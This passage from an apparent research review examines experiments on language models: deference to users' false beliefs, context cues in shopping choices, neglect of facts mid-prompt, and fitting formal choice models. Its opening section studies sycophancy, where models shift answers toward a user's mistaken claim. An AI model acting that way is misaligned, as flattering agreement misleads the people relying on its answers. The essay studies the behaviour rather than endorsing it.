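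They also tested whether models agree in order to please. Some prompts said that the user would see the answer, and others that only a private grader would. The models understood this instruction, and the experiment included a points game in which the best choice depended on who would see the response, to check that they could use it. The user's false belief had about the same influence whether the user or only the grader would see the answer, which is fairly strong evidence that the models weren't calculating how to win approval in the moment. Training for approval may still have taught them a habit of agreeing that no longer depends on the audience.

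A model that rarely defers to the user may resist correction from any source. When Shapira and colleagues included questions that the models had initially got wrong, with suggestions pointing to the right answer, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. But Opus 5 also followed credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. In two small open models, disabling 1,000 parameters chosen for their role in sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable corrections. Both results fit the view that deference to users largely consists of giving claims in the prompt the wrong weight.

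Models do not favour every source, however. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), a human and another language model gave the tested models conflicting advice. Models that changed their answers tended to move towards the human's advice when the human was described as an expert, but away from it when the human was described as a friend. A general tendency to agree with people would not produce that reversal.

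### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated the full experiment on a 2026 model, but several studies test parts of it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) presented identical answers either as the model's own or as part of the user's message. Across six open models, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers presented as the model's own, depending on the confidence measure. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in them, by 8 to 22 points. Sycophancy predicts the opposite, because a model that tends to agree with the user should be more confident in the user's answer.

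Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, whether or not the model had chosen it, so the effect comes from the label and not from any reasoning that led to a choice. At least one version of the prompt also changed "the answer" to "your answer" in the question about how sure the model was, and that wording may account for part of the difference.

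Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found evidence against the idea that Qwen3.5-27B sticks to an answer because the answer is its own. The model first solved a problem, and Ni then replayed its reasoning and answer before a note recommending a wrong option. Replaying a correct solution removed most of the note's effect, whether the prompt presented the solution as the model's own or as another participant's. Replaying a wrong solution made the error harder to correct, with a note giving the right answer fixing 80% of wrong answers without the replay but only 23% with it.

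These results can be reconciled with the ownership control, because Ni replayed full solutions while Kumaran and colleagues showed only a letter. A written argument gives the model something to evaluate regardless of who wrote it, but a bare letter from a source of unknown accuracy gives it very little. Li, Wu and colleagues reach a similar view from coin-toss experiments on nine open models, whose resistance to new tosses depended on how the prompt presented the old ones. Under Bayes' rule, 64 old tosses should count as much as 64 new ones. In the experiments, they counted as much as 20 to 53 new tosses when the prompt listed them in order, and 9 to 151 when it summarised them as totals. When the models first wrote down the counts in their reasoning, the range was 58 to 67 for both forms. On this view, a model works out how firmly to hold an answer each time from whatever the prompt contains,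 instead of storing it.

Models do not always overreact to opposing evidence. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark in which new facts can overturn earlier conclusions, found confirmation bias in nearly all the models it covered. Several correctly identified that a new fact weakened a conclusion but still answered that the conclusion followed. Models also differ greatly in how easily they change their answers when challenged. Ni cites a 2026 experiment by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

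Even in one model, how much a claim influences the answer depends on more than its source. Ni placed the same false note at different points in the prompt, using questions that Qwen3.5-27B almost never gets wrong. A note that only named an option caused errors in 10.9% of cases when it came before the question, in the system message, and 21.7% when it came after the options. When Ni added a persuasive false argument, the pattern reversed, and the note caused errors in 67.2% of cases when it came just before the question and 40.4% when it came after the options. The model had given no earlier answer and the source was the same in both positions, so neither attachment to an earlier answer nor deference to the source predicts this reversal.

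## Does context redirect a model's attention or only change its answer?

A model may recommend the cheaper of two jars of jam to one shopper and the more expensive jar to another who mentions a gift card. One explanation is that the gift card makes the model give more weight to quality and less to price. Another is that it makes the model favour the more expensive jar without changing the weight of either feature. Only the first explanation is about attention in the psychological sense, but both predict the same recommendation.

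### Two meanings of attention

In decision research, attention to a feature is the weight it has in the choice. Researchers measure it by changing the feature and observing how much the choice changes. If a higher price hardly affects which jam a model recommends, the model's attention to price is low, whatever happens inside the network.

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, attention is a calculation done by components called attention heads. For each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head also computes a set of numbers, called a value, from each token, and passes on the weighted average of the values. A large model has dozens of layers with many heads in each.

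A large weight in this calculation doesn't show that a token matters to the answer, because the token's effect also depends on its value. For example, if a head gives the price a weight of 0.9 and the quality a weight of 0.1, but their values are 0.1 and 5, the price contributes 0.09 to the average and the quality contributes 0.5. In later layers, the position of the price also contains information from earlier tokens, so a weight on that position isn't only a weight on the price.

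*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that in texts of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first token in all but the two lowest layers. The first token usually carries little meaning, but removing it harms the model badly because the attention weights must add up to 1, so its large share goes to other tokens. The first token therefore matters to the calculation for reasons other than its relevance to the question.

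Earlier research on simpler networks points the same way. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often didn't correlate with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that high weights tended to matter more than low ones, but that the highest weight often had little effect on the decision. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who argued that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation in every case and proposed tests for when it can be one.

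### A theory of treats and necessities

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating attention from choices. It tests a theory of human choice that Shleifer helped to develop, presented in *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026). According to the theory, people first group a problem with similar ones they have solved before, and this category determines which features they attend to. In a farm shop, jam may resemble past purchases made for pleasure, so the shopper attends more to quality. In a convenience store, it may resemble past necessities, so the shopper attends more to price.

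The theory gives each jam a value:

value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price.

The weights α_Q and α_P (alpha) represent attention to quality and price. The shopper picks the fancy jam if α_Q times the difference in quality is larger than α_P times the difference in price.

Suppose the standard jam costs $4 and scores 50 for quality, while the fancy jam costs $8 and scores 70. If the shopper sees jam as a necessity, let α_Q be 0.10 and α_P be 0.60. The fancy jam's advantage is then 0.10 × 20 − 0.60 × 4, or −0.4, so the shopper picks the standard one. A context that suggests pleasure might change the weights to 0.12 and 0.50, which makes the advantage +0.4. But a general push of 0.8 towards the dearer jam, with the weights unchanged, also makes it +0.4. The two accounts only come apart when the price or the quality of the fancy jam changes:

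| Advantage of the fancy jam | Original options | Price $4 higher | Quality 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | −0.4 | −2.8 | 1.6 |
| Pleasure, with new weights | 0.4 | −1.6 | 2.8 |
| Pleasure, with a general push | 0.4 | −2.0 | 2.4 |

In the necessity context and after a general push, the price increase lowers the advantage by 2.4 and the quality improvement raises it by 2.0. With the new weights, the price increase lowers it by 2.0 and the quality improvement raises it by 2.4.

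With a language model, researchers can measure the advantage as the logit of the dearer option minus the logit of the standard one. Choice rates would be a poorer measure because they change less near 0 and 100%. A fall of 1 in the logit difference lowers a 50% chance to 27%, but a 95% chance only to 87%, so a general push could look like a change in sensitivity. Leaving out some controls, Sun and colleagues fitted

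logit difference = a + b × pleasure + c × log ratio + d × pleasure × log ratio.

"Pleasure" is 1 for a pleasure context and 0 for a necessity context. The log ratio measures how much the researchers have raised the premium product's price or quality. The coefficient b measures the overall shift in choices between contexts, and d measures the change in sensitivity to price or quality. The theory predicts a positive d for both features, because a pleasure context should weaken the negative effect of price and strengthen the positive effect of quality.

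### The experiment and its results

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote descriptions of 100 products, each in five versions of rising price and quality. GPT-5.4 scored the quality of each description without seeing its price. Sun and colleagues paired each version with the next one up, in both orders, which made 800 choices. Each choice appeared once with a neutral sentence such as "I need a chef's knife" and once with each of ten cues, in five pairs:

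| Cue | Pleasure version | Necessity version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curiosity and a possible upgrade | Replacement "without overpaying" |
| Shop | Specialist page with staff picks and quality notes | Comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | Gift card | Ordinary bank account |
| Justification | Small treat after a demanding project | Ordinary, practical purchase |
| Focus | Experience of using the product | Completing the purchase and comparing trade-offs |

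These 8,800 questions measured the effect on choices. To measure sensitivity, Sun and colleagues asked them again with ten prices for the more expensive product, from the original price to twice that (88,000 questions). They also asked them with five slightly different levels of quality (44,000), bringing the total to about 140,000. The 12 models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and seven smaller Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models.

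Every model chose the more expensive product more often after pleasure cues than after necessity cues, on average more than twice as often. The treat cue had the largest effect, raising the rate by 248% relative to an ordinary purchase, and the gift card cue had the smallest, at 36%. Most of the gap came from necessity cues lowering the rate, since the rate after the neutral sentence was on average 2.8 times closer to the pleasure rate than to the necessity rate. The models therefore tended towards the more expensive product by default.

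The models' sensitivities to price and quality did not change as the theory predicts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini didn't provide logits, so the analysis covered the other ten models, each with five pairs of cues, for 50 combinations. In 26% of them, the pleasure cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as predicted. In 12% both changes were opposite to the prediction, and in 62% only one was as predicted. If each sensitivity rose or fell at random, about 25% of combinations would show both predicted changes. Of the 100 individual changes, 57 were as predicted, which is a slight lean in the human direction but much less than the theory requires.

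Every model chose the more expensive product less often when its price was higher and more often when its quality was better, so erratic choices don't explain this result. On average, doubling the price ratio lowered the product's share of choices by 15 percentage points, and doubling the quality ratio raised it by 44 points.

The shop cue produced both predicted changes in six of the ten models, more than any other cue. But its wording mentions price and quality directly, so these models may have followed a hint about what to compare. A hint is not always enough, because the reason for shopping did not produce both changes in any model, even though its necessity version warns against overpaying.

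The 26% figure may also understate the agreement with the theory, which is mainly about the ratio of the two weights. If a pleasure cue raised α_Q from 0.10 to 0.15 and α_P from 0.60 to 0.66, the model would accept a larger price increase for each extra point of quality, as the theory predicts, but the test would still count this as a failure on price. Comparing the ratios would test the theory more directly. It would also be unaffected by a cue that only made a model more decisive, since that would raise both weights by the same proportion.

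Sun and colleagues conclude that language models make decisions through different mechanisms than people do. This assumes that people would show both changes on the same questions, but the experiment didn't test any people. The predictions came from the theory and from earlier human studies, which used somewhat different cues. So the results are good evidence that these models don't reweight features consistently, but weaker evidence that they differ from people.

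### Do models sort purchases into categories?

The evidence better supported the other half of the theory, that shoppers first decide what kind of purchase they are making. A person who has recently bought many things for pleasure should more readily class the next purchase as pleasure. To imitate this, Sun and colleagues placed eight example problems before a neutral question. The examples involved other products and left out the choices, so the model had no answers to copy. When all eight examples had pleasure cues instead of necessity cues, the share of more expensive choices rose from 49% to 74%.

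Cues should also matter most when a product's category is unclear. GPT-5.4 rated each product from purely functional to purely for pleasure, with dish soap and measuring tape near the functional end and watercolour paints and greeting cards near the other. Cues changed choices most for products in the middle. But this test used choice rates, so a cue may have had little effect on some products because the model already chose the same option almost every time.

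Another test avoids that problem by using logits. The less certain a model was after the neutral sentence, the more the cue shifted its logits. A general push would shift them equally for every product, and a fixed change in the weights given to price and quality would shift them most where the options differed most on those attributes. The result matches neither prediction. Categorisation predicts it, but so does any account in which a cue has more effect when the model is unsure.

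One such account is that the model infers what the user wants. Every prompt ended with the question "Which option should I choose?", so the model was giving advice, and a shopper who mentions a treat may well prefer the better product. If so, changing the recommendation isn't an error. The gift card is the clearest candidate for a real bias. According to the prompt, the shopper would keep any unspent balance, so a dollar on the card was worth about as much as a dollar in the bank.

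Sun and colleagues raise this rival explanation and suggest that it may be why the frontier models were the most sensitive to context. But it doesn't easily explain the changes in sensitivity. A careful adviser who learns that a shopper wants a treat should also give more weight to quality and less to price. A cruder inference, that the shopper would be happier with the more expensive product, would generally push choices toward that product. That would explain the shift in choices but not the varied changes in sensitivity.

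Researchers could test whether the model infers the shopper's wishes from the cue by having the shopper state an exact trade-off, such as "I will pay up to $1 for each extra point of quality", and including the quality scores. The cue would then add no information about what the shopper wants, so any remaining effect would need another explanation. Researchers could also attribute the cue to a different customer.

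### Does more capacity reduce the effect?

Theories of human choice often explain context effects by limited capacity. People can't consider everything at once, so the context determines what they consider. If the same limit explains the effect in language models, larger models and models that reason before they answer should be less sensitive to context.

Neither prediction held consistently. The two largest Qwen3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest, but Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both reasoned before answering, were more sensitive on average than Qwen3 32B. When Sun and colleagues turned on reasoning in the four Qwen3 models, the effect grew significantly in two and did not shrink in any. Reasoning did produce both predicted changes in sensitivity to the focus cue in all four models, but that cue is almost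 an instruction about what to consider.

This is evidence against the idea that models respond to context because they lack the capacity to compare two products. It is weaker evidence against capacity limits in general, because comparing two short descriptions and two prices takes little of a large model's capacity. Larger models also tend to be trained differently, and Sun and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions or infer what users want may cancel out any gain from size. The two reasoning modes also used different temperatures, which control how random the answers are (0 without reasoning and 0.6 with it).

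Limited attention can also come from a habit the model learned in training, rather than from limited capacity. The model then gives a feature too little weight, and a larger model or more reasoning may not correct this.

### Facts in the middle of long prompts

A long prompt gives a model more to process, so it allows a more direct test of limited attention. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was often highest when the document came first or last and fell markedly when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5, the drop could exceed 20 percentage points.

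Moving a fact without changing its wording or source helps to separate neglect from disbelief. A model that doubts a fact should doubt it in every position. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, adds two useful controls, which are to ask the question with no evidence and to ask it with the evidence alone. The first identifies questions the model can answer from memory. For the rest, the explanations predict different results:

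| Explanation | Fact alone | Fact at either end of a long prompt | Fact in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of the middle | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Disbelief, or inability to use the fact | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Strain from the length of the prompt | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Xia also calculates how much of the benefit of the evidence survives in the long prompt:

share recovered = (long prompt − no evidence) / (evidence alone − no evidence).

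If a model gets 20% of questions right without evidence, 90% with the evidence alone and 55% with the long prompt, the long prompt produces half the gain that the evidence alone does (35 of 70 percentage points). Partial updating in forecasts is different because new information gets too little weight wherever it appears.

The test works best when nothing else in the prompt contradicts the fact. If two documents disagree, a model may treat the later one as a correction, so moving a document can change how believable it is. Position and believability can be hard to separate, as in Ni's experiment with false notes, where a note's effect depended on both its position and its argument.

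Current models neglect the middle of the context much less than earlier models did. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right document among five positions in a set of 20. In English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. This gap can't be negative, so chance probably accounts for part of the smaller figures. Most models still did best when the document was near the beginning or the end.

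Li and colleagues conclude that the problem is smaller in larger models, but most of the improvement came among the smaller models. Averaged over English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, the gap was 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.1 for Qwen3-8B. It was also 4.1 for DeepSeek-V4, which has about 200 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B.

Reasoning made accuracy more even across positions, which it did not do for the product choices. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38% of cases, the version without reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting documents. In 28%, it cited documents but missed the most relevant one, and in the rest the cause was unclear. Only missing the most relevant document looks like neglect, so reasoning may help the model weigh evidence as much as it helps the model find it.

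Other tests suggest that the weakness persists. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that Jev, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 were all least accurate when the key sentence was near the middle of texts of about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Jev's accuracy there fell to 80.4%. But the analysis grouped different questions by where the key sentence happened to be, so the questions in the middle group may have been harder.

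The dip in the middle also depends on how long the prompt is relative to the model's limit. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found a consistent dip only in prompts up to about half the maximum length a model accepts. Near the maximum, models did better the closer the information was to the end.

Long prompts cause problems besides neglect. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the prompt grew, even when the models could perfectly retrieve the relevant information. A similar drop occurred when the evidence came immediately before the question, which fits strain from length better than neglect of the middle. Performance improved when the model recited the evidence before solving the problem.

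### Why the middle gets less weight

The network's design may be part of the cause. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that the first and last tokens influence the output more than the middle ones even before training. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, which favours the beginning, and each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, which favours the end.

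A three-token prompt illustrates this. Suppose each layer replaces every token's content with the average of its own content and that of all earlier tokens. After one layer, each of the three tokens contributes a third of the final token's content. But the second token now also contains some of the first, so after two layers the first, second and third tokens contribute 61%, 28% and 11%. If each layer instead keeps half of its input and takes the other half from the average, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, and the middle token has the least influence.

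Chowdhury measured a similar curve in untrained versions of Qwen2 and GPT-2. In Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, the ratio between the highest and lowest influence grew from about 100 before training to about 1,000 after. Influence here means how much a small change in the input at each position would change the final result, which is different from accuracy. Chowdhury doesn't claim that training can't overcome the pattern. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, add that neither feature alone forces a dip in the middle.

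Training also affects which parts of a list a model recalls best. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list did so almost perfectly but tended to start from the beginning, while those that had to recall only the last few items favoured the end. When GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their accuracy dipped in the middle. Because models could recall whole lists almost perfectly, the network's design doesn't by itself make the middle inaccessible, at least in short lists. Salvatore and colleagues therefore regard the dip as an adaptation to the mixture of training tasks rather than a loss of information.

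*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) also found that the information reaches the network. Simple classifiers could predict the needed fact's position from a model's activations, although facts in the middle of the context took more layers to locate.

The attention mechanism seems to partly explain why models fail to use facts in the middle of a prompt. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) found that the 2023 model Vicuna-7B gave more attention to the first and last documents in a prompt, even after they shuffled the documents. To estimate the effect of position alone, they put the same dummy document in each position, then subtracted the attention it received from the attention to the real document there. When the document with the answer was in the middle of 20, it ranked in the top three for attention 21% of the time before the subtraction and 68% after.

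Hsieh and colleagues then corrected the attention inside the model while it answered, and accuracy improved by up to 15 percentage points. This is much stronger evidence than the uneven weights alone, because changing the weights changed how well the model used the documents. The same correction would probably help less in current models, where the gap is smaller.

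## How are rival formal models fitted and compared?

The equation that Sun and colleagues fitted to the answers to their shopping questions was a simple formal model. It put a number on each part of an explanation, so the explanation could be tested against the data and found wrong. Researchers can also fit several such formulas to the same answers and see which predicts them best. This can distinguish explanations that predict errors in the same direction but of different sizes. The main weakness of this comparison is that one formula will always predict best, even when all of them are wrong.

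### From a formula to a likelihood

Each formula, with its adjustable parameters, is a candidate model. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave language models a series of choices between a gamble and a sure amount. For example, one choice might be between an even chance of winning £12 or losing £4 and a guaranteed £0. In the simplest candidate model, an option's value is its average payoff, which is £4 for this gamble.

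A value is not yet a prediction, because a language model that picks tokens at random won't choose the better option every time. The candidate therefore needs a rule that turns values into probabilities:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ × (value of gamble − value of sure option))).

The parameter μ (mu) sets how consistently the more valuable option is chosen. If μ is 0, both options are equally likely. If μ is 0.5, this gamble has an 88% chance of being chosen, so the candidate assigns the observed answer a probability of 0.88 if the language model gambled and 0.12 if it didn't.

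The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the answers. For three answers with probabilities of 0.88, 0.7 and 0.6, it is 0.37. The product of thousands of probabilities is too small to work with, so researchers add up their logarithms instead. A computer then searches for the parameter values that maximize the likelihood. Candidates that predict numbers, such as the forecasting formulas, are fitted in the same way. Adding a normally distributed error around the forecast gives every possible answer a probability.

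### Charging for extra parameters

Adding a parameter to a candidate can't make its best fit worse, because the search can always set that parameter to a neutral value. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore charges for each one:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L).

Here k is the number of parameters, n the number of answers and L the highest likelihood the candidate can reach. Lower scores are better. If two candidates seemed equally plausible beforehand, a score 6 points lower corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 in favor of the lower-scoring one.

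Marks and Vollberg ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, 30 times with 90 choices per run. With about 2,700 choices, BIC adds ln(2,700), or 7.9 points, for each parameter. The risk-neutral candidate, which uses average payoffs, has only μ as a parameter. Its log-likelihood was −1,256.5, so its BIC is 7.9 + 2,513.0 = 2520.9. The expected-utility candidate also raises every amount to a power, so the second £5 can matter less than the first. Its log-likelihood was −1,071.2, and its BIC is 2158.1. The second parameter added 7.9 points to the penalty but improved the fit by about 371 points. The typical probability assigned to Claude's actual choice rose from 63% to 67%.

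A lead of 363 points sounds decisive, but Marks and Vollberg also fitted three other candidates:

| Candidate | Parameters | BIC | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1 | 2520.9 | 74.2% |
| Expected utility | 2 | 2158.1 | 81.0% |
| Prospect theory | 3 | 2147.1 | 85.6% |
| Full prospect theory | 4 | 2041.0 | 86.5% |
| Anticipated feelings | 3 | 3287.8 | 70.1% |

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed for human choices, adds a weight for losses. The full version also lets sensitivity to size differ between gains and losses. The last candidate replaces money with Claude's ratings of how happy or unhappy each outcome would make it. Expected utility fit much better than the risk-neutral candidate but still scored 117 points worse than the best candidate.

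### When the winner is a poor account

Even the best candidate on the list can be misleading. In a second task, Marks and Vollberg asked GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, whether to buy stocks that were equally likely to rise by one percentage or fall by another. Prospect theory scored 43.6 and the risk-neutral candidate 262.7. The fitted weight on losses was 1.106, with a margin of error of about 0.01, which looks like a mild but precisely measured aversion to losses.

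GPT-5 nano's 1,350 choices suggest a simpler explanation than prospect theory. The model bought every stock with a positive average return, none with a negative one, and none of the 184 whose possible gain and loss were equal. The risk-neutral candidate gives each of these 184 ties a 50% chance of purchase, which lowers its log-likelihood by 184 × ln 2, or 127.5. Its total shortfall was 127.7, so practically all of prospect theory's lead comes from ties. Any loss weight slightly above 1 predicts those refusals correctly. The rule "buy only if the average return is positive" would predict all 1,350 choices without any aversion to losses, but it wasn't among the candidates. Marks and Vollberg themselves treat the loss weight as uninterpretable when choices are this predictable.

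A candidate can also win clearly when all the candidates are bad. For Llama 4 Maverick's choices between gambles and sure amounts, the feelings candidate won by more than 700 points. But the language model couldn't see its ratings when it made these choices, and every candidate based on money did worse than assuming a constant chance of gambling. Marks and Vollberg conclude that the feelings candidate was merely flexible enough to fit poorly structured choices.

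Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provided a fairer test because one version of the experiment kept its earlier ratings in the prompt. In that version, the feelings candidate scored 984.8 and prospect theory 1393.3. However, the feelings candidate used a separate curve for each run, whereas prospect theory used the same parameters for all 30. When Marks and Vollberg fitted prospect theory to each run separately, it scored 819.4, better than the feelings candidate even after the penalty for its 90 parameters. The apparent influence of the ratings may therefore only reflect differences between runs.

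### Held-out answers and simulated answers

Researchers can use BIC to estimate whether extra parameters improve a model's fit enough to justify including them, or test this directly with held-out prediction. For held-out prediction, they fit each candidate model to some of the answers and calculate the probability it gives to the rest. In the leave-one-out version, they repeat this for every answer, fitting the model to all the others each time.

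With language models, the choice of which answers to hold out matters a great deal. If the same question appears in 30 nearly identical runs, a held-out answer has 29 near copies in the data used for fitting, so an overly flexible candidate can pass the test. Holding out a whole type of question, such as all gambles with a possible loss, makes the test much harder.

Neither method shows whether the procedure can identify the right candidate. Researchers check this with model recovery. They simulate answers from each candidate, using the real questions and realistic parameters, then fit all the candidates to each simulated data set and count how often the one that generated the data wins. Suppose candidate A wins in 95 of the 100 data sets that came from A, but also in 40 of the 100 that came from B. If both were equally plausible at the start, A has only a 70% chance (95 out of 135) of being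 right when it wins on real data.

Parameter recovery is a narrower test of whether a fit returns the parameter values used to simulate the data. If researchers simulate answers with a loss weight of 1.5, the fit should return a value close to 1.5. If the estimates range from 0.8 to 3, researchers can learn little about the true weight from an estimate based on real data, even if the candidate model is correct.

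Two formulas sometimes give the same predictions, as the noise account and the Bayesian Sampler do for average probability estimates, and then no amount of such data can distinguish them. Researchers can use model recovery to detect this before the experiment, while they can still change the questions.

### Learning from rewards

Reward learning is one of the oldest formal models in psychology, and researchers applied it to language models early. The learner keeps a value for each option and updates it after every result:

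new value = old value + learning rate × surprise.

The surprise is the reward minus the old value. A learning rate of 0 means the value never changes, and a rate of 1 means only the latest result counts.

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) used this formula to study Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. In each of 50 runs, Claude visited four imaginary casinos 24 times each and chose between two slot machines that paid $0.50 or nothing. The prompt listed all earlier results. One candidate model had a single learning rate, and the other had separate rates for good and bad surprises. The comparison favored the second, which had an average probability of 93%, calculated from BIC. Its learning rates were 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones.

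With these rates, a machine's starting estimated value of $0.25 rises to $0.47 after a win but falls only to $0.225 after a loss. After one win and then three losses, the estimate is $0.34, although the machine has paid an average of only $0.125 per play.

In a second experiment, the prompt also revealed what the other machine would have paid, and Claude seemed to learn more from poor results on the machine it had rejected. In a third, some results came from visits by "someone else", and a single learning rate was enough to describe how Claude learned from those. Schubert and colleagues conclude that Claude learned more from results that confirmed its own choices. They also trained small networks to earn as much as possible in such tasks and found the same patterns, so unequal learning may be a sensible strategy here rather than an error.

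### How a habit can imitate unequal learning

A simple habit of repeating the last choice can produce the same behaviour. Suppose two machines both start at $0.25, and a learner plays one of them once. The table shows how likely three learners are to play it again:

| Learner | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of 0.4 for all results | 73% | 27% |
| Learning rates of 0.7 (good) and 0.1 (bad) | 85% | 44% |
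| Learning rate of 0.4 for all results, plus a habit | 85% | 44% |

These figures assume a consistency parameter of 10 and a habit that adds 0.75 to the log-odds of repeating a choice. The second and third learners are indistinguishable after one play. If no candidate model includes a habit, other parameters must account for the repetition, and a low learning rate for bad news does so very well.

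The habit could also explain the other two experiments. When the language model sticks with a machine, it looks as if it believes good news about that machine and bad news about the other one. When someone else makes the visit, no habit forms, because the model didn't make that choice. Schubert and colleagues accept that another process could be behind the pattern. Their study doesn't rule out a habit, because none of their candidate explanations included one.

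Changing the order of the results could separate reward learning from a habit of repeating the last choice. In the reward-learning formula, a machine's value depends only on its own results. Each machine therefore ends with the same value after "H paid, then E did not" as after "E did not pay, then H did", even if the learning rates are unequal. A habit of repeating the last choice predicts different answers, because the last choice was E in the first history and H in the second. Researchers can write either history into the prompt.

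Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, tested whether language models learn how much a machine pays or how it compares with the other machine in its pair. They ran five tasks on GPT-3.5, a version of GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. In one task, one pair of machines paid about $15 and $18, and another paid about $21 and $24. After practicing with these pairs, the models chose between machines from different pairs. A model that had learned the amounts should prefer the $21 machine to the $18 one, while a model that had learned the comparisons should prefer the $18 machine because it was the better of its pair.

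The formula mixes the two:

value of a reward = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value.

Both values run from 0 to 1, and ω (omega) is the weight on the comparison. Payouts in this task ranged from about $12 to $39, so $18 has an absolute value of 0.22 and $21 has 0.33. The $18 machine usually has a relative value of 1, and the $21 machine 0. With ω = 0.13, the average across the tasks under the standard prompt, the $18 machine scores 0.32 and the $21 machine 0.29, so even a small weight on the comparison can reverse the choice.

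Hayes and colleagues fitted eight candidate models and compared them by BIC. Candidates with relative values fitted best more often in four of the five tasks. When the prompt stated which machine had paid more in each round, the average ω doubled to 0.26. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.5% on the practised pairs but fell from 77.1% to 73.4% in the later test. This pattern would be expected if the language models were learning comparisons at the expense of amounts.

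These candidates included a preference for the machine listed first, which gave it a 76% chance of being chosen over an equally valuable one, but they didn't include a habit of repeating choices. Hayes and colleagues point out that unequal learning rates also cause repetition, and that this helped a candidate with absolute values reproduce part of the pattern, though not its full size. Neither study rules out a lasting habit, which might explain more. The language models had usually chosen the $18 machine over its partner and rejected the $21 one, so a preference for machines they had often chosen would also favour the $18 machine.

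### Fixed or moving expectations

People who estimate lengths or durations tend to give answers too close to the middle of the range. A Bayesian explanation is that they combine an uncertain observation with what they already expect. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick, on estimates of line ratios, marker positions, distances in mazes and durations of conversations.

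They compared three main kinds of model: a straight line relating answers to true values, a Bayesian observer with a fixed prior expectation, and a Bayesian observer that updates its expectation after every trial using a Kalman filter. The Kalman filter works like reward learning, except that its learning rate depends on how uncertain the current estimate is compared with the new observation.

Suppose a marker is at 0.7 on a line from 0 to 1, and both observers give the observation a weight of 0.8. The observer with a fixed prior of 0.5 always estimates 0.66. The trial-by-trial observer estimates 0.62 if its previous estimate was 0.3, and 0.74 if it was 0.9. Trial order can therefore distinguish the two observers.

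Ma and colleagues compared the candidates using the Akaike information criterion, which resembles BIC but has a penalty of 2 points per parameter regardless of the amount of data, and found that none fitted best overall. The fixed prior fitted Llama 4 Maverick best in one of the line experiments, while the trial-by-trial observer fitted GPT-5 Mini best in an experiment whose prompt mentioned noise. When the prompt stated the range of earlier values, the evidence for trial-by-trial updating fell sharply, as if the language models had based their expectation on that range.

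Ma and colleagues report no recovery test. Such a test would have shown that the basic versions of these two candidates can't be told apart by their fit under constant conditions, because a fixed-prior observer's estimates fall on a straight line. With a weight of 0.8 and a prior of 0.5, for example, the estimates are 0.8x + 0.1.

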